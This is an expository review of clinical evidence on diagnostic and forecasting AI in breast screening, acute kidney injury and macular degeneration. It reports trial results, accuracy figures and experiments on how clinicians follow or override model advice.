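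*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes a French experiment on whether knowing that a machine made the first reading changes how the second reader behaves. The experiment used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each served as first reader. Four other radiologists then reviewed the first reader's marks and could accept, reject or add to them. All the marks looked the same, and the researchers told the second reader who had made them in only a randomly chosen half of the cases.

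The AI was the radiologists' peer only in sensitivity, at 83.6% against their 84.3%, and the researchers had set its threshold to match theirs. Its specificity was lower, at 71.5% compared with 84.5%. The second readers removed many of its false alarms but not enough to close the gap, so the final decision was right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

Sossavi and colleagues then compared cases matched on whether the first reading was correct. The odds that the second reader would decide correctly were about twice as high when the AI had read first, mostly because second readers rejected its false alarms more readily. Second readers also corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had made the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. They had seen a summary of the AI's performance beforehand, so extra suspicion was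 reasonable. The result contrasts with an experiment in which radiologists often followed deliberately wrong AI ratings.

The second readers also dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI. In six of these cases the reader didn't know that the AI had made the mark, so prejudice against machines probably doesn't explain all 13. The cancers were mostly small or subtle, with a median size of 11 mm, and readers may have rejected the flags because they couldn't see anything convincing.

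This experiment was small, included a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees, and gave readers no earlier mammograms to consult, so its rates are a poor guide to ordinary screening. The comparison between known and unknown first readers is more reliable because assignment was random. One author works for the company that makes the AI.

### An AI that checks women two people have cleared

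A model can also serve as an extra reader after the usual double reading, where it can help even if it is no better than the two human readers. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tried this with an AI called Mia during live screening in Aberdeen in 2023. Their GEMINI study covered 10,889 women and is reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

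Two people read every mammogram in the usual way, with arbitration where necessary, and no one involved saw the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three readers looked again, this time with the AI's regions of interest shown. This happened for 1,345 women, about one in eight. The readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found through routine reading.

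So finding each extra cancer took about 122 further reviews and five recalls. Most reviews were quick, with 63% taking 30 seconds or less. Of the recalled women, 20% had cancer, about the same share as in the centre's routine screening. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive.

Arbitrators had already reviewed four of the 11 and decided against a recall. A second look with the AI's mark changed the outcome. This is close to what the peer view recommends, because readers treated the disagreement as a reason to re-examine the image rather than as a final answer, and sometimes they saw something new.

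The readers rejected the AI's advice for the other 1,290 women. In just over half of these cases, they said they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms. In another 30% they judged the marked area to be benign, and in 7% the AI had marked harmless calcium in a blood vessel. Three-year follow-up was not yet available, so nobody knew how many of these women had a cancer that the readers should have caught. In the London study, arbitrators overruled the AI on some women who did have cancer. Where these women had earlier mammograms, readers said the images had changed their decision in about two thirds of cases.

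In GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues also simulated a system in which the AI counts as the second reader when it and the first reader both clear a woman, and a person does the second reading otherwise. This would have caught all 106 cancers found by routine screening while cutting the reading workload by 37%. Jongsma and Sand had objected that agreement with an opaque model needs checking by another physician. In this study, when the first reader and the AI both cleared a woman, a second human reader found no additional cancers. With only 106 cancers, though, the simulation could have missed a true loss of up to about 3%.

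Adding the extra AI check to this arrangement would have found 10.4% more cancers than routine screening, with about the same number of recalls. Human reads would fall by 31% if one person reviewed each of the AI's extra flags, but by 19% if three people did. Those figures assume that first readers would be just as careful if they knew that no other person would look at most women's images. GEMINI could not test this assumption because its readers always worked with a human partner.

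### What the MASAI trial tested

The largest randomised evidence comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which tested a different arrangement. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, with those at low or intermediate risk going to one radiologist and those at high risk going to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single radiologist. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who decided whether to recall the woman.

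Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results in January 2026.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the fall in interval cancers was not. The true interval cancer rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI. This met the trial's main aim of showing that the rate would be no more than 20% higher. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that cancer detection was 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI reduced reading workload by 44.2%.

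These results are better than the London arbitrators', but the sensitivities are not comparable. Gommers and colleagues didn't count next-round cancers. Leaving them out of the London study would raise its sensitivity from about 49% to 69% for the AI version, and from 48% to 68% for the two readers. The screening intervals, populations and AI systems also differed.

In MASAI, the AI influenced who looked at a mammogram and where they looked, but it didn't have a peer's vote. A radiologist who thought a mark was harmless didn't have to take the disagreement to a panel. The improvement might have come from the marks, from giving high-risk mammograms to two radiologists, or from radiologists taking more care when they knew the risk was high. The trial's results support the workflow as a whole but don't show how much each part contributed.

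MASAI is hard to use as evidence for deferring to the AI, because its radiologists were free to ignore the system and women did at least as well as under double reading. However, the AI effectively determined which women, 90% of the total, would have their mammograms read by only one radiologist.

### What an override costs and saves

The London study shows the trade-off most clearly. Arbitrators who overruled the AI's flags spared 2,307 healthy women a recall but missed 93 cancers, or about 25 healthy women for each cancer. Accepting all of those flags would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, and sensitivity from 49% to about 62%.

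Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how bad a needless recall is compared with a delayed diagnosis. The threshold formula for treatment also applies here. About 4% of the women in the overruled group had cancer, so recalling them all makes sense if the benefit of finding one cancer earlier outweighs the harm of about 25 unnecessary recalls. The number of recalls per woman helped is actually higher, because a flag in the wrong place may not lead doctors to the cancer. If only the 48 women with at least one correctly marked cancer would have benefited, there would have been nearly 50 recalls for each of them.

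Overruling the AI mostly meant losing an improvement on ordinary double reading, not doing new harm, because the original readers had also missed 80 of the 93 cancers. Women with the 52 next-round cancers had to wait about three years for another chance to have them found at screening. The NHS had caught the other 13 of the 93 at the time, but arbitrators in the two-person version lost about as many screen-detected cancers overall, roughly 26 compared with 27 in the AI version.

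Near-equal accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether to follow the AI or the reader when they disagree. In Aberdeen, at most a few of every hundred women whom only the AI flagged are likely to have had a cancer that further tests could have found, and readers confirmed a cancer in fewer than 1% of these women. Arbitrators can therefore reasonably reject most of the flags that only the AI raised. But they can also reject nearly all of them, miss many of the cancers that only the AI found, and still be right in nearly every case.

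A larger trial may show how this works with real patients. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 30 UK screening sites are testing software in place of the second reader, with 700,000 women taking part. The number of cancers that arbitrators dismiss will matter as much as the AI's accuracy.

Programmes could also reduce the harm from overrides without accepting every flag. In the London study, the AI scored each box it drew, but arbitrators never saw the scores, so a box that barely crossed the threshold looked the same as one far above it. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence, using earlier mammograms in its predictions, and sending women straight to recall when the AI is very confident. Under the last option, arbitrators could no longer override the strongest flags but would still judge the weaker ones.

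## Kidney injury and macular degeneration: forecasts clinicians cannot easily check

A second look can sometimes settle a disagreement about a mammogram, but clinicians have to wait for the outcome to settle one about a forecast. Partly for this reason, models that forecast kidney injury and macular degeneration are common examples of AI as an authority. Their developers also report that the models are more accurate than doctors, though the size of the difference depends on what information the doctors had.

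Acute kidney injury is a loss of kidney function over hours or days that mostly affects people who are already ill. Doctors diagnose it when creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, builds up in the blood, or when the patient passes too little urine. They grade its severity from stage 1 to stage 3. Chronic kidney failure usually follows a decline over years, after which the patient needs dialysis or a transplant. An acute injury makes chronic disease more likely, but forecasts of acute injury cover the next few days, compared with years for kidney failure.

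In wet macular degeneration, abnormal blood vessels grow under the central retina and leak. NIHR Evidence's *Artificial intelligence predicts development of wet AMD* explains that early treatment can stop the disease from getting worse but can't reverse existing damage. Up to half of people with late-stage wet disease in one eye later develop it in the other.

### Two days' warning of kidney injury

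The kidneys lose more than half their function before blood creatinine rises, and the rise comes about 48 hours after the damage, according to *The potential for artificial intelligence to predict clinical outcomes* (Kelly, Chevarria and colleagues, 2021). A good forecast could therefore give doctors more time than a creatinine test does.

In 2019, DeepMind published a model trained on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It predicted 55.8% of all episodes of acute kidney injury in hospital, and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis, up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alerts for every true one. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* gives its area under the curve as 0.921 for the 48-hour forecast, which means the model ranked patients very well even though it missed more than two in five episodes.

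About half of the alerts counted as false were for patients who did have a kidney injury during the same hospital stay, but not in the 48 hours after the alert. Some of these alerts came too early, which a doctor might forgive, and others came after the injury had happened.

Most of the veterans were men. Researchers at the University of Michigan later rebuilt the model and tested it in women. For stage 3 injuries, the area under the curve was about 0.84 in men and 0.71 in women, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. Adding more women to the training data largely closed the gap in a general population, but not among veterans. Jie Cao, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* that sample size alone could not explain such differences. A clinician treating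 a female veteran therefore can't rely on the headline figure or assume that more data has fixed the problem.

Other models have lost less accuracy in new hospitals. *Machine learning for acute kidney injury* describes a 2021 model for general inpatients whose area under the curve was 0.88 where it was developed and 0.84 elsewhere. But the area under the curve gives little indication of how many alerts staff will receive. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* argues that researchers don't evaluate such models the way hospitals would use them. A model that reassesses every patient many times a day has many chances to raise a false alarm, and the usual accuracy measures don't count the interruptions.

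### Where the model beat physicians

*Deep-learning-based real-time prediction of acute kidney injury outperforms human predictive performance* (Rank, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2020) compared a model with physicians at a heart centre in Berlin. The model used 96 routine measurements, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and urine flow, and updated its forecast every 15 minutes. The researchers took the records of 350 patients who had undergone heart or chest surgery and picked one moment in each record. They hid everything after that moment, then had the model and a physician each estimate how likely the patient was to develop a stage 2 or 3 kidney injury within seven days of the operation.

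The model's area under the curve was 0.901, compared with 0.745 for the physicians. Specificity was similar (84% for the model and 83% for the physicians), but the model predicted 85% of the injuries and the physicians only 59%. Rank and colleagues had designed the study to show that the model was no worse than physicians, and they report that the size of its lead surprised them.

The lead varied with how far away the outcome was. For patients who did not develop kidney injury, the times below are measured to the end of observation, usually discharge.

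| Time until the outcome | Patients | Model's area under the curve | Physicians' area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 hours | 54 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 2 to 6 hours | 63 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 6 to 12 hours | 63 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 12 to 24 hours | 74 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 24 to 48 hours | 60 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 2 to 7 days | 36 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Between 2 and 6 hours ahead, the physicians almost matched the model. Between 24 and 48 hours ahead, when a warning would be more useful, they caught 39% of the injuries and the model caught 77%. The physicians may have done poorly in the top row because they lacked information, since patients whose kidneys failed that soon had usually just left surgery. Each row covers few patients, so the exact figures are uncertain.

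The test put the physicians at a disadvantage because they worked from old charts and could not examine patients, order an ultrasound or judge by eye whether a patient was retaining fluid. None was a kidney specialist, although Rank and colleagues point out that intensive care units rarely have one available around the clock. But unlike the model, the physicians saw every drug the patient had received and a written description of the operation.

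The researchers had also chosen the patients so that half would develop an injury, and had told the physicians so. In the hospital's ordinary surgical population, the rate was about 10%. If the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity there, it would correctly flag about 85 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 144. About 37% of its flags would be correct, compared with 84% in the experiment. The share could be even lower, since the model's area under the curve fell to 0.85 in a separate test with a 10% injury rate.

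The quantity of data may not have been the physicians' only difficulty. A version of the model that used only creatinine had an area under the curve of 0.805, compared with the physicians' 0.745. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the model's covers forecasts throughout each patient's stay rather than at one moment. Still, the physicians had the same creatinine results and much other data, and they apparently predicted less accurately.

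### Where it did not

Flechet, Falini and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning versus physicians' prediction of acute kidney injury*, made a similar comparison in five intensive care units in Leuven, Belgium, using patients who were in the hospital at the time. Of the 252 patients, 30 (12%) developed a stage 2 or 3 kidney injury within a week. The researchers asked physicians on the units for forecasts at admission, on the first morning and after 24 hours, without showing them forecasts from the model, AKIpredictor.

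| | Berlin | Leuven |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed the injury | 50%, by design | 12% |
| What the model used | 96 measurements, updated every 15 minutes | Three facts at admission, with more added later |
| What the physicians used | Past charts | Whatever they knew about current patients |
| Number of physicians | 7 | 43 |
| Model's area under the curve | 0.90 | 0.75 at admission, 0.89 on the first morning, 0.89 after 24 hours |
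| Physicians' area under the curve | 0.75 | 0.80, 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Physicians' typical error | Risk too low | Risk too high |

The physicians scored higher than the model at all three points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With so few injuries, the study could easily have missed a real advantage for either the physicians or the model. It shows that the Leuven physicians were strong forecasters, but does not establish that they and the model performed equally well.

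The physicians had several advantages over the AKIpredictor. They could examine the patient, and they usually made their forecasts later than the model's, by an average of 68 minutes at admission and 140 minutes on the first morning. In intensive care, two hours of urine output can change a forecast. When more than one physician gave a forecast, Flechet and colleagues averaged the forecasts, which tends to cancel individual errors. The AKIpredictor was also limited. At admission it used only the patient's blood glucose, whether doctors suspected sepsis, and whether the patient needed drugs or a device to support circulation. Its developers had trained it to predict injuries defined by creatinine, but the study also counted those defined by low urine output.

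The two studies don't contradict each other. A model with a large stream of data outperformed physicians who had only a chart, while a simple model did not outperform physicians who saw the patient in person. Neither study compared a data-rich model with physicians at the bedside, which is the comparison that matters most for deference.

The opposite errors in the last row are harder to explain. The Berlin physicians were used to a rate of about 10% and may not have adjusted enough when the researchers told them it was 50%. But that would not explain why the Leuven physicians overestimated a rate of 12%. Perhaps physicians everywhere overestimate small risks of a serious complication.

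Overestimating risk matters more for some decisions than for others. Flechet and colleagues calculated when acting on a forecast would be better than treating every patient or none. At admission, using the physicians' forecasts was better only for treatments worth giving at a risk of 26% or less, while using the model's was better up to a risk of 74%. The physicians' forecasts would therefore be adequate for deciding on closer monitoring, which is worthwhile even at a low risk. The model's would be better for deciding whether to give a toxic drug that only high-risk patients should receive.

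Combining the model's forecasts with the physicians' ranked patients no better than the physicians had alone, but it brought the probabilities closer to the true rates. The model was therefore most useful to these physicians for correcting their estimates of how high each patient's risk was, while they could keep their own judgment of which patients were at higher risk.

Physicians also had some sense of when their predictions were reliable. At admission, their area under the curve was 0.85 when they felt highly confident and 0.74 when they didn't. Senior physicians did better than junior ones at every time point. A hospital might therefore get more from a model by offering its forecasts to junior staff and anyone who is unsure than by sending them all to everyone.

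### Forecasting chronic kidney failure

The kidney failure risk equation covers a much longer period. It uses a patient's age, sex, kidney filtration rate and urine protein level to estimate the chance of needing dialysis or a transplant within two or five years. Since 2021, England's guideline for chronic kidney disease has advised GPs to refer adults whose five-year risk is above 5% to a specialist.

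Anyone with a calculator can reproduce the result, so the equation is not opaque like DeepMind's model. The equation's forecasts are harder to check against outcomes, though, because it may take five years to learn whether a patient with a five-year risk of 20% develops kidney failure. An older patient may die of something else first, and then nobody finds out whether the kidneys would have failed.

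Nephrologists (kidney specialists) make this kind of forecast themselves to decide when to send a patient for surgery to prepare a blood vessel for dialysis, which can take months to heal, and when to start planning for a transplant. Comparing the equation with their estimates is therefore a fair test of an existing skill. The comparison must also cover whether each gets the level of risk right, because a nephrologist who ranks her patients perfectly but puts every risk at twice its true level would send some of them for surgery they never need.

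The equation's forecast is clearly useful because clinicians can prepare for what it predicts. It is often less clear what they should do when the forecast is of acute kidney injury.

### Whether a warning helps the patient

A kidney injury alert doesn't identify the cause of the injury or the right treatment. In *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside an enigma*, Pierce, Sterckx and Van Biesen (2021) give the example of low urine output, which they describe as the most common trigger for an alert. The most frequent response is to give fluid, which helps a dehydrated patient but can be disastrous if the low output has another cause. A patient with a failing heart may end up with fluid in the lungs. Doctors may also respond to a false alert by reducing or stopping a drug that can harm the kidneys but that the patient needs.

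Flechet and colleagues are less concerned about false alarms, arguing that wrongly classifying a patient as high-risk does no harm because current prevention is mostly supportive. This is reasonable if staff respond by watching the patient more closely, but not if they give fluids. An accuracy study doesn't record what staff do after an alert, so it can't show whether false alerts cause harm.

In a randomised trial published in the BMJ in 2021, F. Perry Wilson and colleagues at Yale studied 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury at six hospitals. Doctors saw an alert in the electronic record for about half of them. Within two weeks, 21.3% of the patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury, compared with 20.9% of the others. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died in the alert group and 8.6% in the other. This difference could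 be due to chance, since those hospitals had only 765 of the patients, but it is still a serious warning that an extra alert may harm patients.

Wilson's alerts identified injuries that had already begun, so they don't directly show what a forecast would do. A forecast gives doctors more time, but it also brings more false alarms, since some of the predicted injuries will never happen. Doctors need an effective response to both alerts and forecasts.

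In a later trial, published in JAMA in 2024, researchers tried to supply one. A physician and a pharmacist reviewed each patient soon after an alert and sent the treating doctors recommendations for that patient. Among about 4,000 patients, 19.8% of those whose doctors received recommendations had one of the same bad outcomes, compared with 18.4% under usual care. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. Kelly, Chevarria and colleagues report that earlier attempts to use alerts to bring in a nephrologist had mixed results. They also worry that frequent false alerts could overwhelm kidney services.

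Rank and colleagues cite evidence that a fixed set of precautions, begun straight after heart surgery in high-risk patients, reduces kidney injury. The precautions include managing fluids carefully, controlling blood sugar and avoiding drugs that harm the kidneys. A model that identified the right patients for this care could be useful even if doctors never learned why it had identified them. But researchers would need to test the forecast and the precautions together to find out.

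### Forecasting disease in the second eye

People with wet macular degeneration in one eye go to hospital regularly for treatment, and staff usually scan both eyes. *Predicting conversion to wet age-related macular degeneration using deep learning* (Yim, Chopra and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that uses these scans to forecast whether the second eye will develop the wet form within six months. The data came from 2,795 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which built the system with DeepMind and Google Health.

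The scans use optical coherence tomography, which produces a three-dimensional picture of the layers of the retina. The system works in two stages:

1. One neural network divides the scan into 13 categories of tissue and other features, including drusen, the small fatty deposits typical of the disease.
2. Two further networks estimate the risk, one from the original scan and the other from the tissue map, and the system combines their estimates.

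The tissue map lets the system use signs that doctors already know, while the original scan may contain others. Yim and colleagues say in *Using AI to predict retinal disease progression* (2020) that they chose a six-month window so that a warning would come at least two visits ahead.

They report two thresholds. One gives 80% sensitivity and 55% specificity for each scan, and the other gives 34% sensitivity and 90% specificity. According to *SD-OCT Biomarkers and the Current Status of Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Progression*, about 20% of second eyes convert to the wet form within two years, or roughly 5% in six months. *Stochastic Siamese MAE Pretraining for Longitudinal Medical Images* (2025) also reports 5% within six months in data from HARBOR, a clinical trial of patients with the disease. At that rate, 1,000 scans would give these results:

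| | High-sensitivity threshold | High-specificity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Converting eyes flagged | 40 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| False alarms | 428 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 9% | 15% |
| Risk if the system doesn't flag the scan | 2% | 4% |

At the stricter threshold, a flag raises an eye's estimated risk from about 5% to about 15%. An ophthalmologist who expected the disease after every flag would still be wrong about six times in seven. Repeated scans also give the system more chances to be wrong. False positives affected 17% of eyes at the stricter threshold and 56% at the looser one, counting by eye rather than by scan.

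### What it means to beat the experts

ESCRS's *Using AI to predict AMD progression* describes how Yim and colleagues compared the system with three ophthalmologists and three optometrists, each with at least ten years' experience. When everyone had a single scan, the system did better than five of the experts and matched the sixth, an optometrist. When the experts also received earlier scans, retinal photographs and clinical information, the system still did better than five of them and about as well as the other, this time a retinal specialist.

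Reena Chopra, one of the researchers, told AOP in *AI collaboration develops an early warning system for AMD* (2020) that the result indicated "signals within OCT scans that only the AI can detect". That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that clinicians have little practice at this forecast. Yim and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians don't routinely make it and say it wasn't clear beforehand that the task was possible. An ophthalmologist looks for disease that is present now and sees the patient again in a few weeks. She has no reason to write down a six-month probability, so she never learns how accurate her forecasts are. The experts did better than chance but differed widely from one another, as people often do at an unfamiliar task.

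The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the system is an authority in the sense that a dermatologist is one for a GP. Unlike a radiologist who loses to a model on mammograms, these experts lost at a task nobody had trained them to do. Some might have improved quickly after practising on a few hundred scans and seeing the answers.

The system's accuracy was also modest. *Automated large-scale prediction of exudative AMD progression using machine-read OCT biomarkers* reports an area under the curve of 0.745, which happens to match the figure for the Berlin physicians whom the kidney model outperformed. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the match shows that clinicians may learn little from the claim "better than experts" about how far to rely on a forecast.

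The same paper presents a rival model with an area under the curve of 0.847 on a similar group of patients. It predicted 63% of conversions with a false positive rate of 13.5%, although its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 37% to 88%. The two models ran on different data, so the rival isn't necessarily better.

In 2020, there was also no treatment to prevent the wet form. Yim and colleagues mainly suggest using the forecasts to adjust how often high-risk patients attend and to select people for trials of preventive treatments. More frequent visits would help only if doctors then caught the disease early enough to save some sight. Many of these patients were already attending often because of their other eye, which limits how much earlier doctors could catch it.

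### Tests in other clinics

Yim and colleagues tested their system on patients from the same hospital group that supplied its training data, which can overstate how well a model would perform elsewhere. *Optical coherence tomography imaging biomarkers associated with neovascular age-related macular degeneration* describes a different model that forecast wet macular degeneration three months ahead. Its area under the curve was 0.96 on data from the HARBOR trial but 0.82 on scans from ordinary patients at an eye institute.

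Aljied, Saggu and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariable Prognostic Models for Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, reviewed 20 studies of models that forecast late disease, including Yim's. Developers had relied heavily on the same few groups of patients, mostly of European ancestry. Only six studies addressed calibration, and few tested a model on outside data. The review concludes that the models are "exploratory rather than clinically actionable". Its search ended in December 2024, and developers have since run larger tests. *A Disease-specific Retinal Aging Biomarker for Predicting Progression* (2026), for example, reports a model built on one large US trial and tested on more than 5,000 eyes from its successor. The test patients were new, but the two trials belong to the same research programme and may resemble each other more than two ordinary clinics would.

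Comparisons between models and experts can involve very few patients. *Prediction of fellow eye neovascularization in type 3 macular neovascularization* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a model with an experienced examiner on one subtype of macular degeneration. The test set had only 18 patients, so one patient changes accuracy by more than five percentage points.

Some of the more developed recent work with clinicians concerns diagnosing existing eye disease. In *AI Workflow, External Validation, and Development in Eye Disease Diagnosis* (Chen, Keenan and colleagues, 2025), 24 clinicians graded the severity of macular degeneration in 240 patients from photographs, with and without AI. Their average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, rose from 37.7 to 45.5 with the AI's help. The AI alone scored higher than 19 of the 24 clinicians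 did with its help. The same model scored 39 on patients in Singapore, and further training on additional images raised that score to 52.

*Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring* (2025) tested, at two centres in England, AI that judges whether wet macular degeneration under treatment is active. It concluded that the AI could reduce both overtreatment and undertreatment. An ophthalmologist can check the AI's judgment by looking for fluid on the scan.

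Chen's study also suggests a way to make forecasts easier to check. Doctors already estimate a patient's risk of late disease with the severity scale, which is based on visible features such as drusen size and pigment changes. If software reported those features and then looked up the risk in a published table, a clinician could correct a misjudged feature, although she still couldn't verify the forecast itself. She would also lose any additional information a neural network finds in the whole scan, so whether this approach is better depends on how much more accurate the network is on her own patients.

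### One alert on the day it fires

Suppose a 68-year-old man had bowel surgery yesterday. At eight this morning, a model like DeepMind's flags him as likely to develop an acute kidney injury within 48 hours. His creatinine is normal, but his record shows that he passed little urine overnight and is taking ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys.

| What the physician wants to know | Can she find out this morning? |
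|---|---|
| Is the information in the record correct? | Yes. She may find that a kinked catheter explains the low urine output |
| Is there a risk she can reduce? | Often. She can examine him and review his drugs |
| Has the injury already begun? | Only partly, because creatinine can stay normal for about two days |
| How often are such alerts correct at this hospital? | Only if the hospital has kept a record |
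| Will his kidneys be injured? | No |

The normal creatinine is a poor reason to dismiss the alert, because the model has already used it and the clinician would expect a normal result early in an injury. The kinked catheter is a much better reason, because the model treated the low urine reading as accurate. US rules on whether clinicians can independently review software's recommendations make most sense for errors like this, which she can find without knowing how the model works.

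If the catheter is fine, the alert has roughly a one-in-three chance of being correct. Switching the patient to another painkiller would do little harm, so it would be sensible even if the risk were only a few per cent. Postponing an urgent scan because the contrast dye might strain his kidneys could kill him if he is bleeding, so a one-in-three risk may not be enough to justify the delay. The clinician can act without settling whether the model is right, but she needs to know what harm each action would do if the model were wrong.

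Two days later, his creatinine is still normal. The alert may have been false, or stopping the ibuprofen may have prevented the injury, and his record cannot show which. Even an abnormal result can be ambiguous, because the same forecast can be right under one definition of kidney injury and wrong under another. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 interpretations of the diagnostic criteria in research on automated detection, and 95% of the studies ignored urine output. In Berlin, about one in nine injuries met only the urine criterion. In Leuven, the AKIpredictor's area under the curve on the first morning was 0.94 when the researchers used creatinine alone and 0.87 when they also counted urine output.

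A hospital that checks a model's alerts against patient outcomes has to account for the injuries that treatment prevented. Suppose the model issues 300 alerts, and 100 of those patients would develop a kidney injury if nobody intervened. If the staff prevent 25 of the injuries, only 75 alerts will appear correct, and the model's apparent accuracy will fall from 33% to 25%. A hospital that tracked only this figure might switch the model off even though its alerts had helped prevent injuries.

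To avoid this, a hospital could show the alert for a randomly chosen half of the flagged patients and compare injuries between the two halves. Detecting a fall from 33% to 25% would take about 1,000 alerts, or a little over three months at ten a day. Testing macular degeneration forecasts would take longer, because each forecast needs six months of follow-up and relatively few eyes convert. By the time a hospital has checked a five-year forecast of kidney failure, treatment may have changed so much that the results no longer apply to its current patients.

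## How clinicians trust, follow and override diagnostic AI

Automation bias leads clinicians to follow a diagnostic model when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion leads them to override it when it is right. Telling them to change how much they trust the model only reduces one error while increasing the other, unless they can tell its good advice from its bad. The London mammography arbitrators mostly couldn't do this. They overruled the AI's correct flags on missed cancers about as often as its false alarms.

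### What each mistake costs

Suppose a clinician is right in 80% of cases, each case has two possible answers, and she and the model make their errors independently. Out of 1,000 cases:

| Model's accuracy | Only the model is right | Only the clinician is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 160 |
| 90% | 180 | 80 |
| 95% | 190 | 40 |
| 99% | 198 | 8 |

A clinician who always follows the model gets cases wrong when only her own judgment was right, and one who always overrides it gets cases wrong when only the model was right. As the model improves, always following it becomes much safer, while always overriding it becomes only a little worse, because the model can correct at most the 200 cases she would get wrong on her own.

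These counts weight all mistakes equally, regardless of harm. If following wrong advice usually means a missed cancer and overriding right advice usually means an unneeded scan, following could still be the worse habit. For that to be true with a 95% accurate model, the missed cancer would have to be nearly five times as harmful as the scan.

As the track-record argument for preemption implies, following wrong advice is not always a sign of bias. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers must show that people follow a model more than its record justifies, or that wrong advice makes them do worse than they would have done alone.

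### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The best-known experiments are several years old, and most of them used advice that researchers had deliberately made wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a rating for each. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

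| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Approximate score on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The experiment is famous for showing automation bias, and even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the last column, which follows from the other two, shows that the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by following the AI more. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists scored less because they gave a wrong rating to about 6 of the 28 mammograms with correct suggestions and got only about 2 of the other 12 right.

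The radiologists also had some reason to trust the AI. Someone who began with no idea of its accuracy and then saw it get 10 out of 10 right could reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and had a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use.

The experiment didn't include readings without advice, so it can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone on the 12 mammograms. This matters because real models tend to make mistakes on hard cases. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, gave 69 physicians chest X-rays that a real model had read, a third of them wrongly. On the X-rays it misread, physicians who saw the model's answer were right 27% of the time,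 compared with 24% for those who didn't. The wrong advice did no visible harm, because most physicians would have misread those X-rays anyway.

An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023, did include a baseline. Its 457 hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a standard model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while advice from deliberately biased models lowered it by about 11. One of the biased models diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, a bias crude enough that a hospital would hopefully notice it.

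In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues found that good AI advice improved clinicians' diagnoses of skin lesions. *Man, Machine, or Both?* notes that the least experienced clinicians gained the most. When Tschandl's team altered the AI's probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, the advice misled clinicians at every level of experience.

### Whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors respond differently to advice from an AI than to advice from a colleague. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays, two of which came with wrong advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

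Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnostic accuracy. Wrong advice made both groups less accurate, whatever its supposed source. So the radiologists expressed some algorithm aversion without acting on it. Apparent automation bias may often be a more general tendency to follow advice.

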